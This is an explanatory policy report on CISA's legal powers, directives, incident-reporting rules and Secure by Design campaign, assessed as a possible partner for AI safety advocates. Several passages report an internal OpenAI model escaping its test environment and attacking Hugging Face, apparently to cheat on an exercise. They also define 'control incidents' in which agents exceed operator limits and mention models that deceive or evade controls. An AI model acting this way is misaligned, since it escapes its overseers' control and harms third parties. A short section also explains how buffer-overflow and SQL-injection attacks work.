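# CISA and civilian cybersecurity agencies as partners for AI safety

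## What civilian cybersecurity agencies do and why AI safety advocates might want them as partners

A civilian cybersecurity agency is a public body that helps government offices, companies and ordinary people keep intruders out of their computers. In the United States, that body is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security. CISA protects the federal government's civilian networks, while other agencies carry out espionage and cyberattacks. CISA also advises the owners of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and telecoms whose failure would seriously harm the country, though it has few powers to compel them.

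AI safety advocates, who try to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, have reasons to take an interest in civilian cybersecurity agencies. Thieves and foreign spies want to get into the computers that hold the most capable AI models. The models can also break into computers themselves, and in 2026 some of them did so without being told to. People who care about AI safety disagree about whether a shared concern with computer security is enough for a partnership.

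### An ordinary day's work

Most of CISA's work is unglamorous, and its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, is a typical example. CISA warned that attackers had begun using tools such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, in which a large language model directs software agents through the stages of a break-in. It recommended measures that would have been familiar ten years earlier: taking machines off the open internet where possible, installing security updates promptly, giving each account only the access it needs, dividing networks into compartments, keeping logs where an intruder cannot alter them, and rehearsing the response. CISA reasoned that these tools let attackers hit more organisations faster but leave their methods and targets much the same. It also referred readers to warnings from the FBI, CISA's Canadian and British counterparts,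 Google and Microsoft.

The same alert shows the agency helping after a breach. By November CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. A spokesperson would not say how many were at federal agencies, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, puts the overall number of attacks on American government and private systems at thousands a day.

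CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, for example on which security updates to install first. President Trump relied on this power in June 2026 when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order makes an interagency committee responsible for defending national security systems, the Secretary of War for military systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, for the remaining civilian systems.

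Intelligence collection and offensive operations use many of the same skills as defence, but for a different end. An intelligence service breaks into foreign systems to read what is there, and a military cyber unit may break in to disrupt them. Both depend on weaknesses that the target has not repaired, while a defensive agency works to get them repaired. Attitudes also differ from those at a civilian agency like CISA. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter quoted the first AI officer at US Cyber Command, whose job covers offence as well as defence, saying that the military's purpose is to some degree to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

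Three other bodies matter here. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does similar work to CISA's but is a division of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems. The US Commerce Department also has a civilian centre for AI testing and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. In 2026 the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for all AI, and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

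### Misalignment and securitization

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, without an outside attacker causing it. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, cites a 2026 case in which an internal OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had instructed the model to do this, and it apparently did so to cheat on a cybersecurity exercise.

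NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on which CAISSI represented its parent body NIST, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden commands does not count, because the attacker instructed it. The document contrasts control incidents, where an AI system is the source, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. An event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments would cause a control incident without a break-in. The agencies' category resembles what safety advocates worry about, but it covers only actions, so it excludes a model that has bad aims and has not yet acted on them.

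*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* takes the international relations term "securitization" from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. In 1998 they described how a speaker persuades an audience that an issue is an urgent threat to survival, which justifies setting aside the usual political rules. Calling an issue securitized in this sense means only that the audience was persuaded, whether or not the threat is real. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* uses the word more loosely, for any shift of AI capabilities, or of decisions about them, from civilian and commercial hands to the national security world.

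An example from June 2026 fits both senses. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the second of which is notable for finding security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that officials acted before the testing process the President had ordered ten days earlier could have started, apparently on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' restrictions.

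### The case for a defensive partner

Until recently, few people in either field would have proposed a partnership between AI safety advocates and civilian cybersecurity agencies. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* is by someone who began working on the security of AI systems in 2020. At the time, effective altruists, whose movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, did not count the subject as AI safety, and most cybersecurity people the writer knew doubted that AI would change their field much.

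*Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft*, a student memo from April 2023, makes one of the earlier arguments for involving CISA. A large model is expensive to train but costs comparatively little to run, so a thief who copies the file gets most of the value for almost nothing. It argues that companies will guard against theft less than they should, because much of the harm falls on other people and because a thief in a country where the company had no prospect of selling takes few customers away. Theft matters for AI safety because a stolen model could intensify the race between China and the United States and lead both to neglect safety measures. The memo recommends that CISA assess the risk, keep records of thefts and sabotage, hire people who understand model security, bring AI companies into its threat-sharing schemes and work with NIST on standards.

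The author also acknowledged that he or she may have picked the wrong agency. CISA deals mostly with what criminals do with a stolen model, and preventing the theft itself would be a more natural task for it if the government classed AI models as critical infrastructure. This limits the argument. CISA can contribute usefully to work on model theft, but it isn't the obvious agency to lead that work.

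Testing is the other shared interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo from the time of the US AI Safety Institute, describes a scenario in which a company finds that a new model can discover and exploit software flaws on its own. The company reports this to a government coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems, then arranges for the developer and infrastructure operators to use it to find and patch them before an attacker does. The memo proposed putting the coordinating office in the Commerce Department, at $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports. It also considered CISA for that role, listing as advantages the agency's experience in running information-sharing across government and with companies, and the Department of Homeland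 Security's ability to hold advisory meetings behind closed doors. Some safety advocates would consider closed meetings a disadvantage.

Trump's June order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, led by the Treasury with support from the NSA and CISA. It has begun taking in flaws from across industry, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Work on measuring AI's cyber capabilities is less advanced. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, and several of the experts it consulted complained that too little data is shared. AI safety researchers could help here because they have spent years building evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

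CISA also has connections that a newcomer would take years to build. In June 2024 it ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026 it joined the NSA and bodies in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in advising software makers on how to work with outsiders who report flaws. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, has called for the government to empower the agency to work with AI companies and international partners to find and fix the worst weaknesses, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) make a similar case that doesn't depend on CISA. They think the federal government has concentrated on protecting AI systems and neglected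 attacks that use AI against everything else.

Another reason to work with CISA is that it has no offensive team that might adapt a method for catching misbehaving agents for use in attacks. Leicht adds a political reason to prefer civilian agencies in general. While they stay involved, some political oversight survives and Congress can still correct course. Once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. However, Leicht's example of a civilian agency that earned back a role in these decisions is CAISI, which doesn't show that CISA could do the same.

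Misaligned AI agents may in time become a problem for cyber defenders themselves. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and O'Brien broadly welcomed Trump's order. But O'Brien pointed out that using AI agents to defend hospitals and power grids places them next to the most critical systems before research on aligning and controlling them is finished. An agency that promotes AI-enabled defence therefore has a practical reason to want that research done. This seems a firmer basis for cooperation than asking cybersecurity officials to take on other people's worries about the distant future.

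### The worry about any security partner

Leicht's earlier essay explains why safety advocates find the security world tempting. Republicans have little appetite for regulating AI as a commercial technology, but might agree to make it more reliable as a strategic one. Leicht thinks this approach has serious drawbacks. Officials can dismiss outside experts as ignorant of secret capabilities and make decisions out of public view. Budgets and contracts rarely go away. Commercial competition becomes military, which increases the temptation to cut corners on safety. By 2026 Leicht had come to see securitization as more or less unavoidable, and *Locked Down* is mainly about how to distribute the resulting power.

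Other critics focus on the framing of AI as an arms race. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that an us-versus-them framing wins government support but also gives China a reason to join a dangerous contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers create a nearly irresistible argument against regulation at home when they treat AI leadership as national security. AI companies have used the same language in their submissions to the government. Advocates who stress security to get safety rules could therefore end up with fewer of them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, argues that safety groups' own talk of an arms race helps lower safety standards for military AI, and that those standards can set precedents for civilian systems.

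There is also a danger that the field will come to cover fewer risks. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that English speakers use "safety" for things that may be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attacker. When the UK's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute, the Center worried that its focus would narrow to match. Misalignment by definition involves no outside attacker, so it is the risk most likely to be neglected.

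These critics mostly have armies, intelligence agencies and heads of government in mind. Their arguments are somewhat weaker when the partner is a civilian agency that advises hospitals to install updates, but they still have some force because CISA belongs to a government with wider aims. The June order refers to "global AI dominance", and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race and intends to win it. The order also assigns CISA to help design a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, in which the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models the government's scheme covers.

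Some people who share the safety advocates' fears want closer ties with the national security establishment. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that transparency alone cannot manage the risks, including problems of control and alignment, and that the country should treat AI labs as strategic national assets. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, has set up an institute to inform the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress (*CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*), presumably because it expects them to make the decisions. That may be right, but they will take some persuading. The Institute for Security and Technology titled its survey of national security professionals *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, which its lead author is sure would have influenced the results.

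### What a prospective partner should ask

A defence-only agency looks like the less dangerous partner, provided that it really is defence-only and that anyone listens to it. Six questions would help an advocate check both conditions.

1. What may the agency do? A partner that can only advise needs a different approach from one that can give orders, and CISA's binding directives reach civilian federal agencies, not AI companies.
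2. What does its programme achieve? CISA has pressed manufacturers to make products secure by design, so that the maker rather than the customer answers for security from the start. Some experts doubted its effectiveness in protecting infrastructure even before its recent troubles, as Axios notes.
3. Do its concepts reach misalignment? CISA presents the security problems of AI as parallel to those of earlier software. That suits model theft well, and a model with aims of its own rather less well.
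4. Is it separate from offence, and does it prevail when defence and offence conflict? CISA writes guidance jointly with the NSA, and the NCSC is part of an intelligence service.
5. Does it feed a race? A warning about Chinese hackers can be accurate and still strengthen the hand of those who want to build faster.
6. Has it the staff and standing to deliver? CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that it was missing from the group the President set up to handle AI. One industry source told Axios that the agency was "at the table, not in the game".

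## What the law lets CISA do and what it cannot do

No law lets CISA order an AI company to fix a flaw in its systems. CISA can make internet providers reveal who owns a vulnerable machine, but otherwise it mostly has to ask private companies to cooperate. Congress gave CISA its powers in several statutes over about two decades, and the statute that named the agency added few new ones.

### The 2018 Act

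The U.S. Congress created CISA in the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, mainly by renaming an existing office, the Department of Homeland Security's National Protection and Programs Directorate. According to a congressional report on the bill, quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the new agency should carry out "existing authorities" more effectively and "build greater trust" with its partners.

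The Act gives CISA's director eleven responsibilities, which include running the agency's cybersecurity and infrastructure programmes, helping to secure federal information systems, coordinating a national effort to protect critical infrastructure, looking after emergency communications, and working with other bodies at home and abroad. The director must also give infrastructure owners analysis and technical help, but only "upon request". The U.S. Code repeats that condition in a separate section on help for private owners.

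The Act calls much of this work "asset response". It covers helping the victims of an attack, finding others with the same weakness, judging how damage might spread through a sector, and advising on recovery. Pursuing the attacker is mainly the FBI's job.

Another part of the Act sets out what the Secretary of Homeland Security may do in this field, largely through CISA. The powers are mild: to receive, analyse, assess, recommend, request and disseminate. The Secretary may also obtain and analyse intelligence that other agencies have gathered, and the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency may lend staff to CISA to help with the analysis.

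The Act does not authorise CISA to break into other people's computers, disrupt a foreign network or collect intelligence abroad. It does not forbid these things either, but a federal agency needs legal authority to act, so the omission is enough to stop CISA from doing them. This is a weaker safeguard than a ban. The director's last listed responsibility is to carry out any other duties "prescribed by law or delegated by the Secretary", so Congress could add an offensive task without repealing anything. The Act also left the powers of every other agency unchanged, so the NSA kept all of its defensive work.

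### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's strongest power is the binding operational directive. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), on how quickly agencies must install security updates, describes these directives as a "compulsory direction" to federal departments and agencies. Older legislation on federal information security gives this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security and requires agencies to comply. The directives don't cover national security systems or certain systems belonging to the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

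CISA issued this directive on 10 June 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reported, the agency was responding to a growing volume of software flaws and to attackers who use AI to exploit them sooner. The directive replaced two earlier ones and ended the requirement to rank flaws by a standard severity score. An agency now has to consider four questions about each flaw:

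- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already used?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, and the agency must work out the first itself. Together, the answers set the deadline, which ranges from three days to 60, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The least dangerous flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. For the most dangerous, the agency must also check whether an intruder is already inside, because an update rarely removes one. CISA's accompanying guidance tells agencies to decide within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue whether it calls for this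 treatment, and to finish a forensic report within 72 hours.

Agencies had until 7 August to rewrite their policies and have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines.

CISA can do little to an agency that misses this directive's deadlines. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that under one of the directives that this one replaced, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports on a different directive, on the security of cloud software. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had not put every required setting in place by the deadline of June 2025, and 78 still had not by the following February. Some of the missing measures were basic,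 such as requiring more than a password to log in.

The test was strict, since an agency that adopted every setting but one would count as failing. Still, the inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives, which is a serious finding about CISA's strongest tool. The directives are "binding" in that agencies have a legal duty to comply, but CISA can't do much about an agency that ignores the duty.

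Directives can still affect private companies through the government's buying power. Inside Privacy notes that the June directive applies to contractors only where their contracts require it, but also tells agencies to review those contracts. Directives can also affect companies through FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would make matching rules mandatory for every certified service from 7 December, rather than waiting until June 2027 as planned. Providers that don't follow the rules can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

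CISA wrote a rule for government offices, and within a week cloud companies risked losing federal customers if they did not keep up with it. An AI developer that sells a certified service to the government is in the same position.

A directive can also harm a single company by barring its products from civilian agencies. In 2017, before CISA had its present name, the Department of Homeland Security used a directive to make those agencies remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker. The department couldn't fine Kaspersky, but the order did the company great harm.

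### Subpoenas and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA scans the internet for vulnerable equipment, but it may know only the numerical internet address of what it finds, such as a water pump controller that anyone can reach online. The internet provider knows which customer uses the address, but privacy law restricts what it may tell the government. Congress therefore let CISA issue administrative subpoenas, which are legal demands for information that don't need a judge's approval in advance, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021.

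CISA can issue a subpoena only if it has found a specific weakness in an internet-connected system, has reason to think the weakness relates to critical infrastructure, and has been unable to identify the owner. It cannot use this power for home computers, phones or household routers. The subpoena can obtain basic customer details from a provider, such as a name, an address and a telephone number. CISA then has seven days to notify the owner. If the provider refuses to answer, the Justice Department can go to court, but the owner is free to ignore CISA's warning.

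The same act created a joint cyber planning office inside CISA to draw up defensive plans with public and private bodies. This provision is the main legal basis for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA launched in August 2021 to bring together technology companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies. The collaborative ran the 2024 tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. Companies join voluntarily and choose what to share, with some legal protection under the 2015 Act on threat sharing.

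CISA's only power here is to convene, though that can be useful when a dozen companies each hold part of the evidence about an attack. By law, the office includes representatives of the NSA and US Cyber Command, so information that a company takes to the collaborative may reach people with other missions. This matters to anyone who chose CISA for its distance from offensive operations.

In September 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry.

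### Why "non-regulatory" is almost right

CISA often describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. For most private companies this is accurate, but there have been two significant exceptions.

CISA used to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security could require these plants to assess their weaknesses, adopt security plans and admit inspectors. It could fine a plant that refused and, as a last resort, order it to stop operating. The 2018 Act moved this programme to CISA, and Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023. The programme shows that CISA can do regulatory work when Congress asks it to, but can easily lose the power to do so.

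The other exception is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022 but whose reporting requirements haven't taken effect yet. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes it as a move from voluntary to mandatory reporting, prompted by attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the east coast fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline. Covered companies will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

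CISA can enforce the reporting requirement, though it cannot impose fines itself. If it believes a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue. A court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

The duty depends on a rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 and was legally required to finish by October 2025. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so as of early December 2026 no private company has to report under CIRCIA, and none is likely to before 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

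Under the rule proposed in 2024, a large AI developer would probably have to report. The proposal covers organisations in the 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure. These include information technology but not AI, which some people want to add. A company in the information technology sector would be covered if it exceeded the government's size limit for a small business, as every leading AI developer does. A smaller company could still be covered if it knowingly supplied the federal government with software or computing services.

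That answer could change. Mascellino notes that many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The National Cyber Director said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* presented the White House review as a last-minute chance to engage. AI safety advocates could use it too, though it is late to ask for anything outside the proposal.

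Even a broad reporting rule would cover only some of the events that matter for AI safety, because the duty to report falls on a company that *experiences* a cyber incident. When OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face was plainly the victim. OpenAI's position would have been less clear. Its own test environment was arguably breached, but it could also argue that the incident happened to Hugging Face. And if a model lied to its developer during testing without compromising any computer system, no one would have to report it.

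The new voluntary reporting form that CISA released in November 2026 has a similar bias. Companies use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A company whose own AI agent had misbehaved might choose "insider threat", but it would be an odd fit.

### A flaw at a frontier AI company

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software a leading AI company uses to run its model and answer users' requests. The flaw would let an outsider run commands on the company's servers, and perhaps read customers' conversations or copy the model. The researcher tells CISA, and nobody seems to have exploited the flaw yet.

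CISA can't order the company to repair it or take the service offline. A subpoena wouldn't help, because CISA already knows who owns the servers.

CISA does have some power over the company's government customers. In an emergency, it could tell civilian agencies to stop using the service until the company had fixed it. The June directive gives CISA a more routine way to apply pressure. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) explains that the directive covers cloud services that agencies use, whether or not FedRAMP has certified them. Each agency is responsible for compliance, however, so the agencies would have to press the company themselves. If the service is certified, the company also risks losing that status. How much this worries the company depends on how much it values federal business, and a developer with hundreds of millions of private users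 might decide that the fix can wait.

If the flaw is instead in a serving program that many organisations run on their own machines, CISA could require every civilian agency with a copy to update it. It could only advise private users, and its acting director "strongly encourages" them to take similar steps.

CISA can ask the company for technical details, a date by which the company will have a fix, and permission to look for intruders on its network. It can also offer its own specialists and bring in other developers that may have made the same mistake. I expect most companies to cooperate at this stage, because they don't want thieves in their servers either.

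CISA could also issue a public alert that names the product and describes the flaw. Once attackers had begun to use the flaw, CISA could add it to the catalogue that sets agencies' deadlines. Its disclosure policy has long allowed it to go public 45 days after first contacting a maker that does not respond, even if no fix exists. This is the nearest thing CISA has to a threat against a private company, but it is a clumsy one, because a public warning about an unrepaired flaw also tells attackers where to look. If they could use the flaw to steal a copy of a frontier model, CISA would have good reason to hesitate.

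If someone exploits the flaw, the company can choose whether to tell CISA. If the final CIRCIA rule resembles the proposal, the company would have to report a serious theft within 72 hours once the rule takes effect. CIRCIA would still give CISA no power to make the company rebuild the system.

### Trust and the power to insist

Defenders of CISA's position argue that its inability to punish companies is useful. A company with an intruder in its network has to decide quickly whom to tell, and its lawyers will worry about fines and lawsuits. They have less to fear from CISA, so the agency may hear about the attack while there is still time to warn others. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection." The law supports this approach by letting CISA shield voluntarily submitted information from public disclosure.

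The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 counts against this plausible argument. Colonial shut down a major fuel pipeline after criminals attacked its computers, but it didn't contact CISA, even though it did not risk a fine from the agency. The FBI brought CISA in. CISA's acting director at the time told senators he doubted the company would have contacted the agency if the FBI had not. Congress passed CIRCIA the following year.

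The record on directives also gives the critics limited support. Federal agencies had a legal duty to secure their cloud software, and most still failed to do everything CISA required. Some may have lacked the staff or money, in which case a fine would not have helped much. But companies with no legal duty seem unlikely to follow CISA's advice reliably when it is expensive.

Trust and compulsion are also easier to combine than this dispute suggests. American pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power over their licences, while the aviation regulator still enforces the rules. CIRCIA is meant to do something similar within one law. Companies must report, but regulators generally can't base an enforcement action solely on what a report contains, and no one can sue a company just for reporting. A company loses much of this protection if CISA has to subpoena it for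 the information.

How much CISA can do for AI safety depends largely on whether developers want its help. A developer that suspects foreign spies of copying its model has good reason to call CISA, which can assist and can't fine it. The developer has less reason to report that its own tests suggest a new model deceives people or evades its controls, because reporting could delay a profitable release and much of the benefit would go to the public and to competitors. CISA's reputation for discretion won't do much to change that. Advocates who want developers to disclose such results will probably need a law that requires it, although Congress could still choose CISA to receive the reports.

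## Secure by Design: what CISA asked of software makers and what it achieved

CISA can't make software companies build safer products, so in April 2023 it launched Secure by Design, a campaign to persuade the whole industry to do so. The campaign is the best evidence so far of what the agency can achieve by asking. Several large AI developers responded, which makes it a useful precedent for advocates who hope CISA could persuade those developers to be more careful.

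### Why makers ship flawed software

A software company usually gains by releasing a product early, because it can win customers before its rivals do and fix the flaws later. If criminals use one of those flaws to break into a hospital's systems, the hospital pays for the recovery, and the licence it accepted probably rules out a claim against the maker. Zabierek and Lord, who led the Secure by Design campaign together at CISA, argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026) that the industry's incentives favour speed to market over customers' safety.

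Customers can't easily correct this by buying better software. Most can't inspect the code, and a carefully built product looks much like a carelessly built one until someone attacks it. A maker that spends an extra six months on security therefore struggles to charge more for its product.

Leaving security to customers is also wasteful. Snowflake, which stores other companies' data, used to let each customer decide whether its staff needed more than a password to log in. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to take data from the accounts of many customers, including AT&T and Ticketmaster. Snowflake could have protected them all by requiring more than a password by default, rather than relying on each customer to change the setting.

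The White House adopted the economic argument in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which called for moving responsibility from users to the organisations best placed to reduce the risk. The strategy also proposed making companies legally liable for insecure software. Only Congress could do that, but CISA could immediately start persuading companies to make their software more secure.

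### The papers of 2023

CISA published the campaign's founding document, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), on 13 April 2023, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It asked software makers to follow three principles:

1. **Take ownership of customers' security outcomes.** The maker should ship products with safe settings already switched on, and shouldn't charge extra for basic protections.
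2. **Embrace radical transparency and accountability.** The maker should publish full and accurate records of its flaws and share what it learns about how customers use its security features.
3. **Lead from the top.** Senior executives should treat security as a business priority and give someone the authority to act on it.

In October 2023, CISA and 17 partners issued a revised version, with eight more foreign or international agencies signing on. Wheeler (2023), in *Secure by Design*, noted that it kept the same themes but had grown from 14 pages to 36, partly because of formatting. The main addition was advice on how makers could show customers that they were following each principle. According to The Title Report, the changes drew on feedback from hundreds of individuals, companies and nonprofits. In December, CISA asked the public for comments.

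The revision also extended the principles to makers of AI systems and models, with the caveat that some of the detailed practices might need to change for AI. This brief addition to a paper about ordinary software rests on the claim that AI is a type of software.

Alongside the papers, CISA and the FBI published short alerts that each asked software makers to eliminate one common type of flaw. One alert covered SQL injection, in which a website puts a visitor's text directly into a database command, allowing the visitor to insert commands of their own. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command.

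### Eliminating a class of flaw

CISA wanted software makers to change their methods so that whole types of flaws could no longer occur, instead of repairing flaws one by one. Memory safety is the best-documented example.

In C and C++, the languages behind much of the world's older software, the programmer has to keep track of how much memory each piece of data needs. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 64-character name, then copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. If an attacker sends 500 characters, the extra ones overwrite the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the computer will carry out next. By picking those characters carefully, the attacker can replace that address and choose which instructions the computer runs. A hacker known as Aleph One explained the technique in an online magazine in 1996, and attackers still use it.

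Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent memory errors from leading to break-ins. The compiler rejects some errors with a message before the program is built, and others crash the program when it tries to write outside the memory it has set aside. Programmers therefore don't have to find each flaw separately to keep attackers from using it.

Google has tested this approach on Android, its operating system for phones, by writing more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages. ThreatDown reported that Google counted 223 memory safety flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Over six years, their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%. Google (2025) reported that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025 and found that the new approach helped its programmers work faster. The earlier counts show that memory safety flaws did decline, so the falling share wasn't only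 due to other kinds of flaw becoming more common.

The method has limits. Rust lets programmers turn off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which they sometimes need to do for speed or to control hardware. The Hacker News (2025) described a serious memory flaw that Google found in one such section of a program for opening image files. Google caught it before any public release, and another of Android's defences would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Cost is a bigger obstacle for most companies, because rewriting a large old program can take years. A memory-safe language also does nothing about weak passwords or SQL injection.

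Android's record is strong evidence that software makers can nearly eliminate a class of flaw. But Google's figures had been improving for about four years before CISA's campaign began, so they are poor evidence that CISA can persuade makers to do this.

### The pledge

In May 2024 CISA turned its principles into a public pledge. CISA asked companies to work towards seven goals within a year of signing:

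- increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- reduce default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product;
- work towards a significant reduction in at least one class of flaw;
- get more customers to install security updates;
- publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of legal action;
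- publish prompt and complete public records of serious flaws, including the type of mistake behind each one;
- make it easier for customers to find evidence of a break-in.

Most of these goals had no minimum standard. For the goal on classes of flaw, for example, a company had to demonstrate "actions taken towards enabling a significant measurable reduction", which it could arguably do before removing any flaws. The goals on outside testing and public records were more definite, because anyone could check whether a company had published the policy or filled in the required fields. Companies were supposed to demonstrate their progress publicly, but they could choose how.

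Sixty-eight companies signed the pledge at its launch. They included Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not among the first signers, and they were still missing from CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* when it listed 267 companies. The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, so all four could have signed for the products they sell to companies. By July 2026 the list had reached 367 names, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

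### What the signers delivered

Some companies reported specific changes. In The Record's late 2024 interview *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the campaign, said that Microsoft had expanded multi-factor authentication and that Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, now required customers to receive automatic updates. He also said that several companies had gone further than the pledge by publishing records of flaws in their cloud services, even where customers had nothing to install. CISA held monthly meetings where engineers could compare methods in confidence, and about 150 people usually came. These meetings may have been one of the more useful parts of the campaign, because engineers can learn more from hearing about a competitor's failed attempts than from reading its public announcements.

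Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" reports that showed measurable progress. By then 248 companies had signed, though none had yet reached its one-year deadline. Around the same time, the founder of Bugcrowd, which signed at launch and connects companies with outside security researchers, complained that many signers had shared nothing tangible.

The deadline for the first 68 companies passed in May 2025. In June, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page, which links to signers' accounts of their progress, listed only ten companies, and only five of those had signed at the launch. The number of companies that made progress was certainly higher. Cable had praised Google's work on secure coding, and Okta and Sophos had described their improvements to The Record, but the page listed none of the three.

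This matters because CISA was relying on the page to hold companies to account. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* had pointed out at the launch that the pledge wasn't legally binding, that companies might pick the easiest goals, and that CISA could do little about it. Cable's answer was that CISA wouldn't remove companies that failed from the list, so customers could notice that they had no report. That is reasonable, since a company might prefer to disappear quietly. But it only works if a missing report means that the company has done nothing, which was often not the case on CISA's page.

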